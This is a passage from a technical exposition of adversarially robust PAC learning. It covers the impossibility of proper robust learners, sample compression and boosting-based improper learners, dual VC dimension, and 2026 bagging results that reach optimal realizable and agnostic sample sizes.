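Nobody would choose H for a practical problem, because its hypotheses fail at isolated points for no task-related reason and the class excludes the one simple rule that works.

The class is contrived, but this doesn't weaken the theorem, which is only about existence. One counterexample is enough to refute the idea, suggested by the classical theory, that finite VC dimension suffices for proper robust learning. The theorem gives no reason to think that most classes behave this way, and Montasser and colleagues leave open whether any neural network class of practical interest does.

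One question is whether the impossibility result depends on the hypotheses' isolated mistakes. These mistakes stop counting if a hypothesis is considered non-robust on an example only when it errs on more than a fraction ρ of the perturbations.

Raman and colleagues show that this relaxation doesn't restore proper learning in general. Their modified construction uses balls as perturbation sets and measures errors by volume. In each ball around a centre, all hypotheses err on the same region, which fills exactly a fraction ρ of the ball, the most error allowed. Each private point becomes a small private region of positive volume, so a hypothesis with a private region in a ball errs on slightly more than ρ of it. The rest of the proof needs only small changes. For every ρ from 0 up to but not including 1, there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under the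 relaxed definition.

So proper learners can fail even when the loss ignores isolated or rare errors. The result still depends on a sharp cutoff, because a hypothesis that errs on exactly 10% of a ball counts as fully robust there, while one that errs on slightly more counts as a failure.

Proper learning can fail even when the comparison with the best member of the class is relaxed. In tolerant learning, the learner's classifier has to withstand perturbations of size r, but its competitor in the class has to withstand slightly larger ones, of size (1 + γ)r. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that for balls in a space of any dimension, and any upper limit on γ, there is a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn in this setting, even if some member of the class is perfectly robust to the larger perturbations.

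The private-point construction suggests why a weaker competitor doesn't help. If all private points lie within distance r of their centres and the centres are far enough apart, the larger ball around a centre contains the same private points as the smaller one. A hypothesis that withstands the smaller perturbations of that centre also withstands the larger ones, so the competitor is as strong as before.

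## How sample compression gives an improper robust learner

Uniform convergence over the robust loss class can fail even when the hypothesis class has finite VC dimension, so a learner that works for every such class needs a different kind of guarantee. Montasser and colleagues used sample compression, which Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in 1986. If a classifier fits all the training examples and can be rebuilt from a few of them, it will probably do well on new data too.

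### Rebuilding a classifier from a few examples

An interval classifier labels the points of one interval +1 and everything else −1. Suppose a sample has positive examples at 3, 4, 6 and 7 and negative ones at 0, 0.5, 9.5 and 10. We can keep only the outermost positive examples, 3 and 7. They are enough to reconstruct the interval from 3 to 7, which labels all eight examples correctly.

This works for every sample that some interval fits. The interval between the outermost positive examples contains all the positive examples. It also lies inside every interval that fits the sample, so it contains no negative examples. If the sample has no positive examples, we keep no examples and label every point −1.

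A *sample compression scheme* for a hypothesis class consists of two rules, both fixed before any data arrive. The first chooses at most q examples from any sample that some member of the class fits, where q doesn't depend on the size of the sample. The second turns the chosen examples back into a classifier that labels the whole sample correctly. Intervals have a scheme of size 2, and axis-parallel rectangles in the plane have one of size 4, which keeps a positive example for each side. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses the rectangles to introduce the idea. For both intervals and rectangles, the rebuilt classifier belongs to the class, but the definition doesn't require this.

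The discarded examples are the reason to trust the classifier. The q chosen examples determine it completely, so the others act as a test set, and the classifier makes no mistakes on them. The test is somewhat biased because the learner looked at the whole sample before choosing what to keep. But the number of ways to choose q examples out of m grows only polynomially with m, while the chance that a bad classifier passes the test shrinks exponentially.

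Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether every class of finite VC dimension has such a scheme. Almost thirty years later, *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) showed that every such class does. The robust learner adapts the scheme from that paper.

### The same argument for robust risk

Now suppose an adversary can move every input by up to 1. The same two examples, 3 and 7, are still enough, but this time we rebuild the interval from 2 to 8, which contains every point the adversary can reach from a positive example. The adversary can move the negative examples at 0.5 and 9.5 no closer than 1.5 and 8.5, so the new interval is robustly correct on all eight examples.

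Lemma 11 of Montasser and colleagues gives the general guarantee. Fix a number q and a rule that turns any ordered list of q examples into a classifier. Draw m examples independently from a distribution D. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that the rule builds from q of these examples, and that has zero robust error on all m of them, satisfies

R_U(h; D) ≤ (q·ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − q)

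To prove it, fix q positions in the sample, such as the third and the eighth for q = 2. The examples in these positions determine a classifier h, and the other m − q examples are independent of it. If h has robust risk above ε, the probability that a given one of the others has no misclassified perturbation is below 1 − ε. The probability that this holds for all of them is below (1 − ε)^(m−q), which is at most e^(−ε(m−q)). There are at most m^q ordered ways to choose the positions. So the probability that any choice produces a classifier with zero robust training error and robust risk above ε is at most

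m^q · e^(−ε(m−q))

Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

For intervals, q = 2, and with 1,000 examples and 95% confidence the robust risk is at most 0.017.

The proof treats "some perturbation of this example fools h" as a single yes-or-no event, so it does not depend on the number of perturbations or the VC dimension of the robust loss class. The rule may also produce any classifier, inside or outside the hypothesis class.

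The lemma gives no useful guarantee for RERM on the whole sample, because the output may depend on all m examples. On the unit square, where the adversary moves points vertically, the badly chosen RERM returns the h_F whose finite set F contains the s values of the entire sample. If we run it on only q of the examples, it returns a hypothesis that is vulnerable at all the others, so its output on one small subset doesn't robustly fit the sample. Combining the hypotheses it returns on several small subsets can give a predictor that does, and the 2019 learner finds such subsets systematically.

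### From infinitely many perturbations to finitely many

Let the sample S contain m examples. In the realizable setting, with probability 1, some member of the class H is robustly correct on all of them. The learner first fixes a subset size n of order d and runs RERM on every subset of n training examples. (The sample size that Blumer and colleagues gave for ordinary learning allows n to be about 127d.) RERM must break ties in a fixed way so that a given subset always gives the same hypothesis. This produces a collection Ĥ of at most (em/n)^n members of H.

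Each member of Ĥ is robustly correct on its own n examples and perhaps on no others. Suppose we have ten training examples in the unit square, all with different s values, and use subsets of size 2, which is smaller than the general guarantee requires but enough to illustrate the steps. There are 45 subsets, and the bad version of RERM returns 45 different hypotheses. Each is vulnerable at the eight examples outside its subset, so its robust training error is 0.8.

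Next the learner inflates the data by replacing each training example (x, y) with all the pairs (z, y) for z in U(x). On the unit square, this turns ten training points into ten vertical segments. If z can come from more than one example, it takes the label of the first. In the realizable setting the labels agree anyway, since one hypothesis is robustly correct on all the examples. A classifier that labels the whole inflated set correctly has zero robust training error, so robustness on the sample reduces to ordinary correctness on this larger set.

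The inflated set is usually infinite, so it is hard for an algorithm to handle directly. But the learner only combines members of Ĥ, so two inflated points with the same label are interchangeable if exactly the same members of Ĥ err on them. The learner therefore keeps one point for each pattern of errors. On the ten segments, each of the 45 hypotheses errs only at its own height, so at most one errs at any point. That leaves 46 patterns, one for each hypothesis erring alone and one for no errors, so the learner replaces the ten segments with 46 points.

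### Swapping hypotheses and inputs

To find how many representatives there can be in general, we fix the hypotheses in Ĥ and count the label patterns that different inputs can produce on them. This reverses the usual VC dimension setup, in which we fix the inputs and count the label patterns that different hypotheses produce.

The *dual VC dimension* d* measures this. It is the largest number of hypotheses that can produce every possible pattern of labels as the input varies. If we write the class as a table with a row for each hypothesis and a column for each input, d* is the VC dimension of the table with its rows and columns swapped.

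For thresholds d* is 1, because no input lies above the higher of two thresholds and below the lower one. For intervals it is 2. Two partly overlapping intervals produce all four patterns, because a point can lie in both, in neither, in only the first or in only the second. Three intervals have six endpoints, which cut the line into at most seven pieces, fewer than the eight patterns needed.

The dual dimension d* can be much larger than d, but Assouad showed in 1983 that it is at most 2^(d+1) − 1. To prove this, suppose that every pattern of labels occurs on some set of 2^j hypotheses, and index these hypotheses by the strings of j bits. For each position i from 1 to j, some input x_i gets the label +1 from exactly those hypotheses whose string has a 1 in position i, since this is one of the patterns. The hypothesis indexed by b therefore labels x_1, ..., x_j according to the bits of b.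 All 2^j labellings of these inputs occur, so d is at least j. If d* were 2^(d+1) or more, we could take j = d + 1 and conclude that d is at least d + 1, a contradiction.

*Elementos da teoria de aprendizagem de máquina supervisionada* (2019) shows that some classes reach the limit. One such class has 2^(d+1) − 1 hypotheses and one input for each possible assignment of labels to those hypotheses. Every pattern of labels therefore occurs, so d* equals the number of hypotheses. The VC dimension is at most d, because shattering d + 1 inputs would take 2^(d+1) hypotheses, one more than the class has. For d = 10, d* is 2,047.

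Familiar classes tend to be far from this. Half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin have d = d*, because the label depends on the inner product of the input and a weight vector, which is symmetric in the two. Montasser notes that d* is polynomial in d for feed-forward networks with threshold activations.

The bound on label patterns from the first section now applies to the dual class. It limits the number N of representatives to about

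N ≤ (e²m/n)^(n·d*)

for points of one label, and at most twice that for both. This is an enormous number, but it is finite, and the learner's guarantee depends only on its logarithm.

### A vote that no perturbation defeats

The learner must still find a list of hypotheses in Ĥ such that, at each representative, more than half of them are right. It builds the list by boosting, a standard method for combining moderately accurate classifiers into a much more accurate vote.

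Boosting needs a moderately accurate hypothesis for every weighting of the data. For any weights on the representatives that add up to 1, the problem is realizable in the ordinary sense, because some member of H labels all the representatives correctly. Ordinary VC theory therefore applies, with the dimension d of H rather than that of its robust loss class. If we draw n representatives at random according to the weights, there is a positive probability that every member of H that fits these n points errs on less than 1/3 of the total weight, so such a set of n points exists.

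Each of these points is a perturbation of some training example. Those examples, with others added if there are fewer than n, form a subset of size n. RERM on this subset returns a hypothesis that is robustly correct on it, so the hypothesis labels the n drawn points correctly and errs on less than 1/3 of the weight. The learner has already run RERM on every subset of size n, so this hypothesis is in Ĥ.

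Boosting starts by giving every point equal weight. In each round, the learner adds to its list a hypothesis that errs on less than 1/3 of the current weight, then multiplies the weight of each point that this hypothesis got right by e^(−2α), for a small constant α. Later rounds therefore put more relative weight on points that the chosen hypotheses often get wrong.

To see that this works, compare one point's weight with the total. In each round at least 2/3 of the total weight shrinks by the factor e^(−2α), so after T rounds the total is at most exp(−(2/3)·T·(1 − e^(−2α))). A point that c of the T hypotheses label correctly has weight e^(−2αc)/N, which cannot exceed the total. Taking logarithms and using 1 − e^(−2α) ≥ 2α(1 − α) gives

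c/T ≥ 2/3 − (2/3)·α − ln N / (2αT)

With α = 1/12 and T = 108·ln N, each of the two subtracted terms is 1/18, so at least 5/9 of the hypotheses in the list are correct at every representative.

(Moran and Yehudayoff reach a similar point without boosting. Von Neumann's minimax theorem, from game theory, turns "for every weighting, some hypothesis is right on 2/3 of the weight" into "some weighted vote is right by 2/3 at every point". Boosting finds an approximation to that vote.)

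The majority vote over this list already has zero robust training error, and Lemma 11 applies to it. But the list has about ln N entries, and ln N grows like d·d*·ln m. Each entry takes n examples to rebuild, so the size of the compressed sample is of order d²·d*·log(m/d), which still grows with m.

The last step, thinning, is due to Moran and Yehudayoff. The learner replaces the list with a random selection from it. For a single input, a fixed number of randomly chosen hypotheses is enough to estimate, to a given accuracy, the share of the list that labels it +1. There may be infinitely many inputs, but the dual class has VC dimension at most d*, so by uniform convergence a selection of order d* hypotheses reproduces all the shares at once to within 1/18. Such a selection therefore exists, and the learner can search for it instead of relying on a random draw. The constant in its size is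 large, because the number of hypotheses needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, and 18² is 324.

Since 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2 and the error is strictly below 1/18, more than half of the remaining hypotheses are correct at each representative. The same then holds at every point of the inflated set, so the majority vote is robustly correct on all m training examples.

### What the vote has that its members lack

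Each hypothesis in the list must correctly classify most of the weight in the inflated set, but it may still misclassify a point in U(x) for nearly every training example x. Boosting ensures only that fewer than half of the hypotheses are wrong at each point in the inflated set, so their majority vote is correct at every point.

On the unit square, each of the 45 hypotheses has robust risk 1, while a vote of any three of them labels the whole square +1 and has robust risk 0. A vote over a longer list, with repetitions allowed, also has robust risk 0 if it is robustly correct on the sample. If some h_F held at least half of the votes, the adversary could defeat the vote at a training example outside F. So each h_F holds less than half of such a vote, and the adversary cannot defeat it at a new s either.

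RERM returns members of H, boosting selects among them, and thinning drops some, so only the final majority vote can produce a predictor outside H. In the unit square example, the vote stays in the class because the class contains the hypothesis that labels everything +1. For the class on which every proper learner fails, the vote falls outside the class, as the vote of three members of H_m does.

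### How many examples it needs

To rebuild the final classifier, it is enough to have the subsets that produced its members, written one after another. The reconstruction rule cuts the list into blocks of n examples, runs RERM on each block and takes the majority vote. It is the same for every sample, as Lemma 11 requires. With n of order d and a number of blocks of order d*, the compression size q is O(d·d*), independent of m. Lemma 11 then gives a sample size of

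O( (d·d*/ε)·log(d·d*/ε) + (1/ε)·log(1/δ) )

for robust PAC learning in the realizable setting. This is Theorem 4 of Montasser and colleagues. No property of the perturbation sets appears in it. By Assouad's bound the sample size is at most exponential in d, so every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable.

For d = 10 the worst-case product d·d* is 10 × 2,047 = 20,470. If we set the hidden constants to 1 and put q = 20,470 into Lemma 11, we need about 3.1 million examples for a robust risk of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. For half-spaces through the origin in ten dimensions, d* is also 10, so the product is 100 and we need about 9,300 examples. The real constants are much larger than 1, so these numbers are useful mainly for comparing the two cases.

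If each perturbation set has at most k points, the inflated set has at most mk points, and boosting needs only about log(mk) rounds. The learner can then skip thinning and compress to O(d·log(mk)) examples, so the bound does not depend on d*. Montasser and colleagues used this argument to reduce the dependence on k to roughly log k.

Compression schemes for ordinary classification can avoid the factor d*. Floyd and Warmuth (1995), in *Sample Compression, Learnability, and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, conjectured that a scheme of size O(d) always exists. Moran and Yehudayoff's scheme can be exponentially larger, because it uses the dual class to reduce the number of hypotheses in its majority vote. In November 2026, Cai and colleagues reduced the size to O(d²·log² d) with a proof found by a system of AI agents, but the conjecture remains open.

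Montasser and colleagues had hoped in 2019 that progress on compression would help with robust learning, but this scheme doesn't carry over directly. It stores points from the data set it compresses, so on the inflated set it would store perturbed points. There may be infinitely many of these, and the count of m^q possible choices in Lemma 11 covers only original training examples. The 2019 learner instead stores the example that each perturbed point came from, and RERM fits all the perturbations of that example.

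### When no hypothesis is perfectly robust

In the agnostic setting, even the best member of H may have positive robust risk, so there may be no vote that is correct on the whole inflated set. Montasser and colleagues handle this by adapting a reduction that *On statistical learning via the lens of compression* (David, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2016) gives for ordinary classification.

The learner first runs RERM on the sample and sets aside the examples on which the resulting classifier is not robustly correct. The rest form the largest subsample S' on which some member of H is robustly correct. In the six-example threshold problem from the first section, RERM fails on one example, so S' has five. The learner then looks for a classifier that is robustly correct on all of S'. Such a classifier makes no more robust mistakes on the full sample than the best member of H, because that member fails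 on every example outside S'.

This comparison depends on the loss being either 0 or 1, so if the best hypothesis gets an example wrong, no other predictor can have a higher loss on it. David and colleagues show that with a loss that takes three values, a problem can be learnable in the realizable setting but not in the agnostic one. Robust loss is always 0 or 1, however complicated the perturbation sets are.

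To fit S', the learner boosts again, now on the training examples themselves. A classifier counts as right on an example only if it labels every perturbation of that example correctly. Members of H can't serve as the moderately accurate classifiers here. On the unit square, each of the 45 had a robust error of 0.8 on the ten examples, far above 1/3. The realizable learner can fill this role. For any weighting of S', it can produce a majority vote with robust error at most 1/3 from M examples, where M is the number it needs for ε = δ = 1/3. Boosting for 1 + 48·ln|S'| rounds, which is 443 rounds for 10,000 examples, gives a combination that is robustly correct on all of S'. The output is a majority vote over classifiers that are themselves majority votes.

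The result is again a compression, now to about M·ln m examples up to a constant. Since the classifier may have a positive training error, the proof of Lemma 11 needs one change. In place of the chance that a bad classifier passes every test, it uses the chance that its error rate on the test examples is far from its true robust risk. That chance shrinks more slowly, and as in ordinary learning the price is a factor of 1/ε² where the realizable bound has 1/ε. The agnostic sample size is

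O( (M/ε²)·log²(M/ε) + (1/ε²)·log(1/δ) )

where M is itself of order d·d*·log(d·d*). For d = 10, d* = 2,047 and ε = 0.1, the leading factor rises from about 205,000 to about 2 million, before any logarithms.

### The price of running it

The 2019 paper set computation aside, and its learner is far too slow to use. It calls RERM on the order of m^d times. With 1,000 training examples and subsets of only ten, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ subsets. Boosting also stores and updates a weight for each representative, which takes time and memory of order m^(d·d*). For half-spaces through the origin in ten dimensions, with the same 1,000 examples, that is 10³⁰⁰. Each call to RERM may also be a hard optimization problem.

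Montasser and colleagues conceded that their learning rule might not be practical, and suggested exploring bagging and other ensemble methods. In 2026 Montasser used bagging to remove the sample size's exponential dependence on d.

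## How bagging reaches the optimal sample size

The sample size of the 2019 compression learner can grow exponentially with the VC dimension d. The only lower bound that applies to every class comes from ordinary learning, and it is linear in d. Two papers closed this gap in 2026. In August, Montasser proved that a number of examples of order

(d + log(1/δ))/ε

is enough in the realizable setting, for every class of VC dimension d and every perturbation set. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri published an independent proof of the same bound, along with an optimal bound for the agnostic setting. Up to a constant factor, no guarantee that covers every perturbation set can be better, because robust learning is the same as ordinary learning when U(x) contains only x.

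(Both papers disclose help from AI models. Montasser used ChatGPT Pro and Codex for several of the ideas and proofs. Hanneke and Shaeiri write that their main technical ideas came out of a long iterative process with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5.)

Both learners use *bagging*, a method Leo Breiman introduced in 1996 that trains the same rule, here RERM, on many random subsamples of the data and takes a majority vote. The 2019 learner also takes a vote over RERMs, but it searches for subsets whose vote is robustly correct on the whole sample. Bagging picks its subsets at random, and the new proofs bound the vote's error on new examples without using compression.

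### Swapping the worst case and the average

Suppose the adversary must choose, before the learner sees any data, a map φ that sends each input x to a single point φ(x) in U(x). The problem is then ordinary classification, because a hypothesis h errs on (x, y) exactly when h(φ(x)) ≠ y. The labels that h gives to the points φ(x_1), …, φ(x_n) determine its errors on n examples, so the class of these error functions has VC dimension at most d. RERM is correct at every perturbation of its training examples, including φ(x_i), so it fits the moved sample perfectly. By the classical theory, its average error on new examples moved by φ is at most of order (d/n)·log(n/d), where n is the number of training examples.

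A real adversary chooses its perturbation after seeing the classifier, so this bound doesn't cover it. But the bound holds for every φ that doesn't depend on the sample, including a very well-informed one. Suppose the adversary knows D and the learning rule. For each example (x, y) it can work out how likely RERM is to err at each z in U(x) when trained on a random sample S, and it can choose the z where this probability is highest. That choice is still a fixed map. So if h_S is the hypothesis that RERM returns on S, the quantity

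average over (x, y) of [ max over z in U(x) of Pr over S [ h_S(z) ≠ y ] ]

goes to zero as n grows, for every class of finite VC dimension. The expected robust risk of a single RERM is

average over (x, y) of Pr over S [ h_S(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x) ]

and this need not go to zero. In the first expression the adversary picks one z that has to work against all samples, and in the second it may pick a different z for each sample.

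On the unit square, the first quantity is 0 and the second is 1, the largest possible gap. The second is 1 because the badly chosen RERM has robust risk 1 on every sample. The first is 0 because at most one h_F errs at any fixed point, and the probability of drawing exactly the sample that leads to that h_F is zero.

To fool a majority vote, an adversary must find one perturbed input z that at least half of the hypotheses misclassify. If we could train robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) on many independent samples, the vote would fail on an example only if at least half of all possible samples led to an error at the same z. By Markov's inequality, the probability of drawing such an example is at most twice the average, over examples, of the largest fraction of samples that lead to an error at a single z. But a learner has only one sample, and the subsamples that bagging draws from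 it overlap, so the bagged vote needs its own proof.

### Testing the vote on left-out examples

Hanneke and Shaeiri call their version *binomial bagging*. For each subset A of the n training examples, the learner runs RERM on A to get a hypothesis h_A. It then takes the majority vote of all 2^n hypotheses. This is the same as flipping a coin for each example to decide whether to keep it, and averaging over all outcomes. RERM may break ties badly, but it must return the same hypothesis for the same examples, whatever their order. Running RERM 2^n times is impossible for realistic n, but a random selection of subsets can approximate the full vote.

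To measure how well the vote does on new data, we can remove example i and build the vote from the other n − 1 examples. If the adversary can defeat this vote at example i, we call that a left-out mistake. Let w be the number of left-out mistakes over all n examples. Because the examples are independent draws from D, each left-out example is equivalent to a new one, so the expected robust risk of a vote trained on n − 1 examples equals the expected value of w/n. So it is enough to bound w for every sample that some member of the class fits robustly.

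The subsets of the other n − 1 examples are the subsets of the full sample that omit example i. The votes in all n tests therefore come from the same 2^n hypotheses, so we can count mistakes across all the tests at once.

The class H on which every proper learner fails is an easy first case. Suppose the data come from D_T on one group of centres X_m, with every label +1, and n is at least 3. (On the empty subset RERM may return a hypothesis from another group, but with n ≥ 3 this can't decide a vote.) Only one hypothesis misclassifies any given private point. So the vote over the subsets that omit example i fails on that example only if RERM returns the same hypothesis, vulnerable at x_i, on at least half of them. That is at least a quarter of all subsets, so RERM can return at most four hypotheses that often.

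Suppose such a hypothesis is vulnerable at r of the n examples. RERM never returns it for a subset that contains any of those r examples, so RERM returns it for at most a fraction 2^(−r) of the subsets. Since RERM returns it for at least a quarter of them, r is at most 2. Four hypotheses with at most two vulnerable examples each give at most 8 left-out mistakes, for any n and any group.

A vote trained on 1,000 examples therefore has an expected robust risk below 0.008 on every D_T in every group. Any proper learner with 1,000 examples has an expected robust risk of at least 1/4 on some D_T in X_1000, and the same is true in every larger group. The vote can still fail on an unlucky sample, since RERM could return the same vulnerable hypothesis for most subsets. But this can't happen often, because a rule without access to T can't ensure that the hypothesis it returns most often is vulnerable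 only at centres the sample misses.

### The counting argument for every class

In a general class, many hypotheses can err at the same point, so counting the hypotheses that win a quarter of the subsets no longer works. Hanneke and Shaeiri count patterns of errors instead. For each of the w left-out mistakes, they fix a *witness* z_i, a point of U(x_i) where the vote without example i is wrong.

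At least half of the subsets that omit i produce a hypothesis that errs at z_i, and these make up at least a quarter of all subsets. The average h_A therefore errs at w/4 or more of the w witnesses. This means that a fair share of the subsets must produce hypotheses with many errors. If a fraction g of the subsets err at w/5 witnesses or more, the average number of errors is at most

g·w + (1 − g)·w/5

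which can reach w/4 only if g is at least 1/16.

Next, write down for each subset A the pattern of witnesses at which h_A errs. The witnesses are w fixed points, so if w is larger than d, the class H can produce at most about (ew/d)^d patterns on them. At least 2^n/16 subsets produce a pattern with w/5 or more errors. Some single pattern of this kind must therefore come from at least

2^n / (16·(ew/d)^d)

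different subsets.

But RERM is robustly correct on the examples it trains on. If h_A errs at z_i, then A must omit example i. So all the subsets that produce this pattern omit the same w/5 or more examples, and only 2^(n − w/5) subsets can do that. Comparing the two counts gives

2^(w/5) ≤ 16·(ew/d)^d

At w = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16·163^d. The inequality fails for d = 1, where it would require 4,096 ≤ 2,610, and for every larger d. It also fails for every larger w, because the left side grows exponentially in w and the right side only polynomially. Hence w is at most 60d.

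We can also think of this in terms of information. An error at z_i reveals that the coin flip for example i came up "omit". If a typical hypothesis erred on a constant fraction of w witnesses, its errors would reveal a number of coin flips proportional to w. But there are only about (ew/d)^d error patterns, so a pattern can carry at most about d·log₂(ew/d) bits. Hanneke and Shaeiri mention that this idea leads to an alternative proof.

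The same argument fails for a single RERM because the witnesses would no longer be fixed. If the adversary could choose a new z in U(x_i) for each subset A, the patterns would consist of robust losses instead of labels on w points. A class of VC dimension 1 can produce all 2^w of those patterns, so the comparison would give 2^(w/5) ≤ 16·2^w, which holds for every w and therefore doesn't bound it.

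The proof does not depend on the size or shape of U(x), because each left-out mistake contributes just one witness. The guarantee for the vote therefore has no log k factor, unlike the guarantee for a single RERM.

The bound also has an explicit constant. The expected robust risk of the vote is at most 60d/n, so for d = 10 about 6,000 examples are enough to bring it down to 0.1. The 2019 bound gave about 3.1 million for the worst classes with d = 10, even with its hidden constants set to 1, although it held with 95% confidence and not only on average. For ordinary learning with the same d and ε, the formula of Blumer and colleagues gives about 5,600 examples.

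### From an average to a high-probability guarantee

A bound on the expected risk gives only a weak high-probability guarantee. By Markov's inequality, the robust risk is at most 60d/(nδ) with probability 1 − δ, and the factor 1/δ grows from 20 at 95% confidence to 1,000 at 99.9%. The optimal bound has log(1/δ) as a separate term, which rises only from about 3 to about 7 over the same range.

Both papers get this term with a technique that Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy developed in 2023 for ordinary learning. It takes the examples in order of arrival and, for each t from n/4 to n − 1, trains the vote f_t on the first t examples and tests it on example t + 1.

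f_t does not depend on example t + 1, so the chance that f_t fails this test equals its robust risk. The number of failed tests in the whole run is therefore close to the sum of the risks.

To bound the number of failed tests, suppose we know which t + 1 examples came first but not their order. Each is equally likely to have come last, so the test of f_t is a left-out test of a randomly chosen example. At most 60d of the t + 1 possible left-out tests can fail, so f_t fails its test with probability at most 60d/(t + 1). Summing these bounds from t = n/4 to n − 1 gives at most 60d·ln 4, or about 83d, expected failures in 3n/4 tests.

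With probability at least 1 − δ, the average robust risk of the f_t is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n. This follows from applying concentration inequalities for sequences of dependent random variables to both steps.

To get a single classifier, the learner takes the majority vote of all the f_t, each of which is already a majority vote. If this vote is wrong at some point z in U(x), at least half of the f_t are also wrong at z and so make a robust mistake on x. The robust risk of the final vote is therefore at most twice the average robust risk of the f_t. This completes the proof of the realizable bound.

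When U(x) contains only x, RERM is ordinary ERM, and the same proof gives the optimal sample size for ordinary learning. ERM on the whole sample can need an extra factor of log(1/ε). In 2016, Hanneke found the first learner that avoids this factor, using a more complicated method.

### Bootstrap samples and pairs of hypotheses

For each voter, Montasser's algorithm picks a random t between n/4 and n − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t training examples, and runs RERM on them. Breiman's original method also uses such draws, called *bootstrap samples*. The random choice of t has the same purpose as the sequence of f_t above.

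The proof returns to the adversary that commits itself to a map φ. The classical bound on RERM's average error at φ(x) has a factor of log(n/d), and for some rules that fit their samples perfectly the factor is unavoidable. Montasser removes it by using a recent result on ordinary learning, which bounds the average of the squared error probability:

average over (x, y) of ( Pr over S [ h_S(φ(x)) ≠ y ] )² ≤ c·d/n

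for some constant c. The square is the probability that two hypotheses, trained on separate samples, both err at φ(x). So although one hypothesis may err slightly more often than d/n, two independent ones seldom err at the same point.

This is enough to analyse a vote. Let a(x, y) be the highest error probability at any single point of U(x). Choosing φ to attain it (or come arbitrarily close) and applying Markov's inequality to its square gives

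Pr [ a(x, y) ≥ θ ] ≤ c·d/(θ²·n)

For a vote over hypotheses trained on independent samples, θ = 1/2, so the vote fails on at most a 4c·d/n fraction of examples.

To handle a single sample T of n examples, Montasser applies this inequality to the uniform distribution over T. Drawing n − 1 examples from that distribution gives a bootstrap sample of T. RERM can err at a perturbation of x_i only if the bootstrap sample misses example i, which happens with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), or at least 1/e. The bootstrap samples that miss i are bootstrap samples of the other n − 1 examples. If the vote over those fails at some z in U(x_i), then at least half of them make RERM err at z, and so do at least a fraction 1/(2e) of all bootstrap samples of T. Setting θ = 1/(2e) in the inequality shows that this can happen for at most a share 4e²·c·d/(n − 1) of the n examples. Since 4e² is about 30, the number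 of left-out mistakes is again at most a constant times d.

Montasser proves a slightly stronger statement, because a real learner takes a limited number of bootstrap samples. With high probability, more than three quarters of the idealized vote is correct at every perturbation of all but a fraction of order (d + log(1/δ))/n of new examples. Random sampling of voters can then change the proportions a little without changing the winning label.

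### When no hypothesis is perfectly robust

For the agnostic setting, let R* be the lowest robust risk in the class. Montasser uses the bagged learner in the 2019 reduction to the realizable setting. The resulting robust risk is at most

R* + O( √( (d·log² n + log(1/δ))/n ) )

This removes the exponential dependence on d but leaves logarithmic factors, and the bound doesn't improve when R* is small. Hanneke and Shaeiri avoid both problems by analysing binomial bagging directly. They have to replace the main fact used in the realizable proof, because RERM may now make robust mistakes on examples in the subset it was trained on.

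The analysis compares RERM with the best member of the class, which makes r robust mistakes on the sample of n examples. For each example i, consider the hypotheses trained on subsets that omit i, and let p_i be the largest fraction of them that err at a single point z_i in U(x_i). Let A be a randomly chosen subset.

- On the examples in A, h_A makes no more robust mistakes than the best hypothesis does, which is r/2 on average.
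- On the examples outside A, h_A errs at the points z_i half of Σ p_i times on average.

The difference between these two numbers measures how well the errors of h_A line up with the coin flips that chose A. The class has few error patterns on n fixed points, and the best match between any of them and n random coin flips is only of order √(dn). Therefore

Σ p_i ≤ r + C·√(dn)

for a constant C. Dividing by n shows that the average p_i exceeds the robust error rate of the best hypothesis by at most C·√(d/n), which is the optimal rate in the worst case.

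This controls the average fraction of voters that are wrong, but a plain majority vote can do worse than that average. It fails on every example with p_i of at least 1/2, and the number of such examples can be up to twice the sum of the p_i. This factor of 2 only changes a constant in the realizable setting, but in the agnostic setting it gives a guarantee of about 2R*, which may be far from R* however much data the learner has.

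For example, suppose that every label is −1, and that on 60% of inputs 52% of the voters predict +1, while on the rest they all predict −1. On average about 31% of the voters are wrong, but the majority vote is wrong on 60% of inputs because it ignores how close each vote was. A rule that required more than 52% of the votes to answer +1 would make no mistakes.

Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore let the learner choose the threshold. Let the *score* of a point be the fraction of voters that label it +1, and let the classifier answer +1 when the score is at least u. Suppose u is drawn uniformly at random from [0, 1]. An example with label −1 fails when u is at most the highest score in U(x), and an example with label +1 fails when u is above the lowest score in U(x). In both cases the probability of failure is the largest fraction of voters that are wrong at a single perturbation. The average robust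 risk over all thresholds therefore equals the average of these fractions over examples, so at least one threshold has robust risk no greater than that average, without a factor of 2.

*An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) also treats a score as a randomized classifier for ordinary learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri use a key lemma from that paper to choose the threshold.

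Finding a good threshold u is easy even though U(x) may be infinite. For each example, only the highest score in U(x) matters if the label is −1, and only the lowest if it is +1. Choosing u is then the problem of learning a threshold on a line, which has VC dimension 1, and the learner can do it by minimizing robust error on held-out data.

The complete learner divides its sample into thirds. It computes binomial-bagging scores for prefixes whose length runs from one third to nearly two thirds of the sample, averages these scores, and uses the last third to choose a threshold u between 0 and 2. The classifier labels everything +1 at u = 0 and everything −1 at u = 2, so both constant rules are always available, including the one that the class H lacks.

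A refinement of the analysis gives the final bound. Hanneke and Shaeiri subtract a small amount α from each p_i and count only what is left above zero. The examples with p_i below α then contribute nothing, and the extra term C·√(dn) shrinks to order d/α, which doesn't grow with n. Ignoring errors below α costs a factor of about 1 + O(α) when the learner turns the scores back into a classifier. The total excess is therefore of order

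α·R* + (d + log(1/δ))/(α·n)

and choosing α to balance the two terms gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, a robust risk of at most

R* + C·( √( R*·(d + log(1/δ))/n ) + (d + log(1/δ))/n )

The learner doesn't need to know α, d or R*, since α appears only in the proof. If R* is 0, the first term in the brackets disappears and the bound becomes the realizable bound. If R* is large, the bound shrinks like 1/√n, so the sample size grows like 1/ε².

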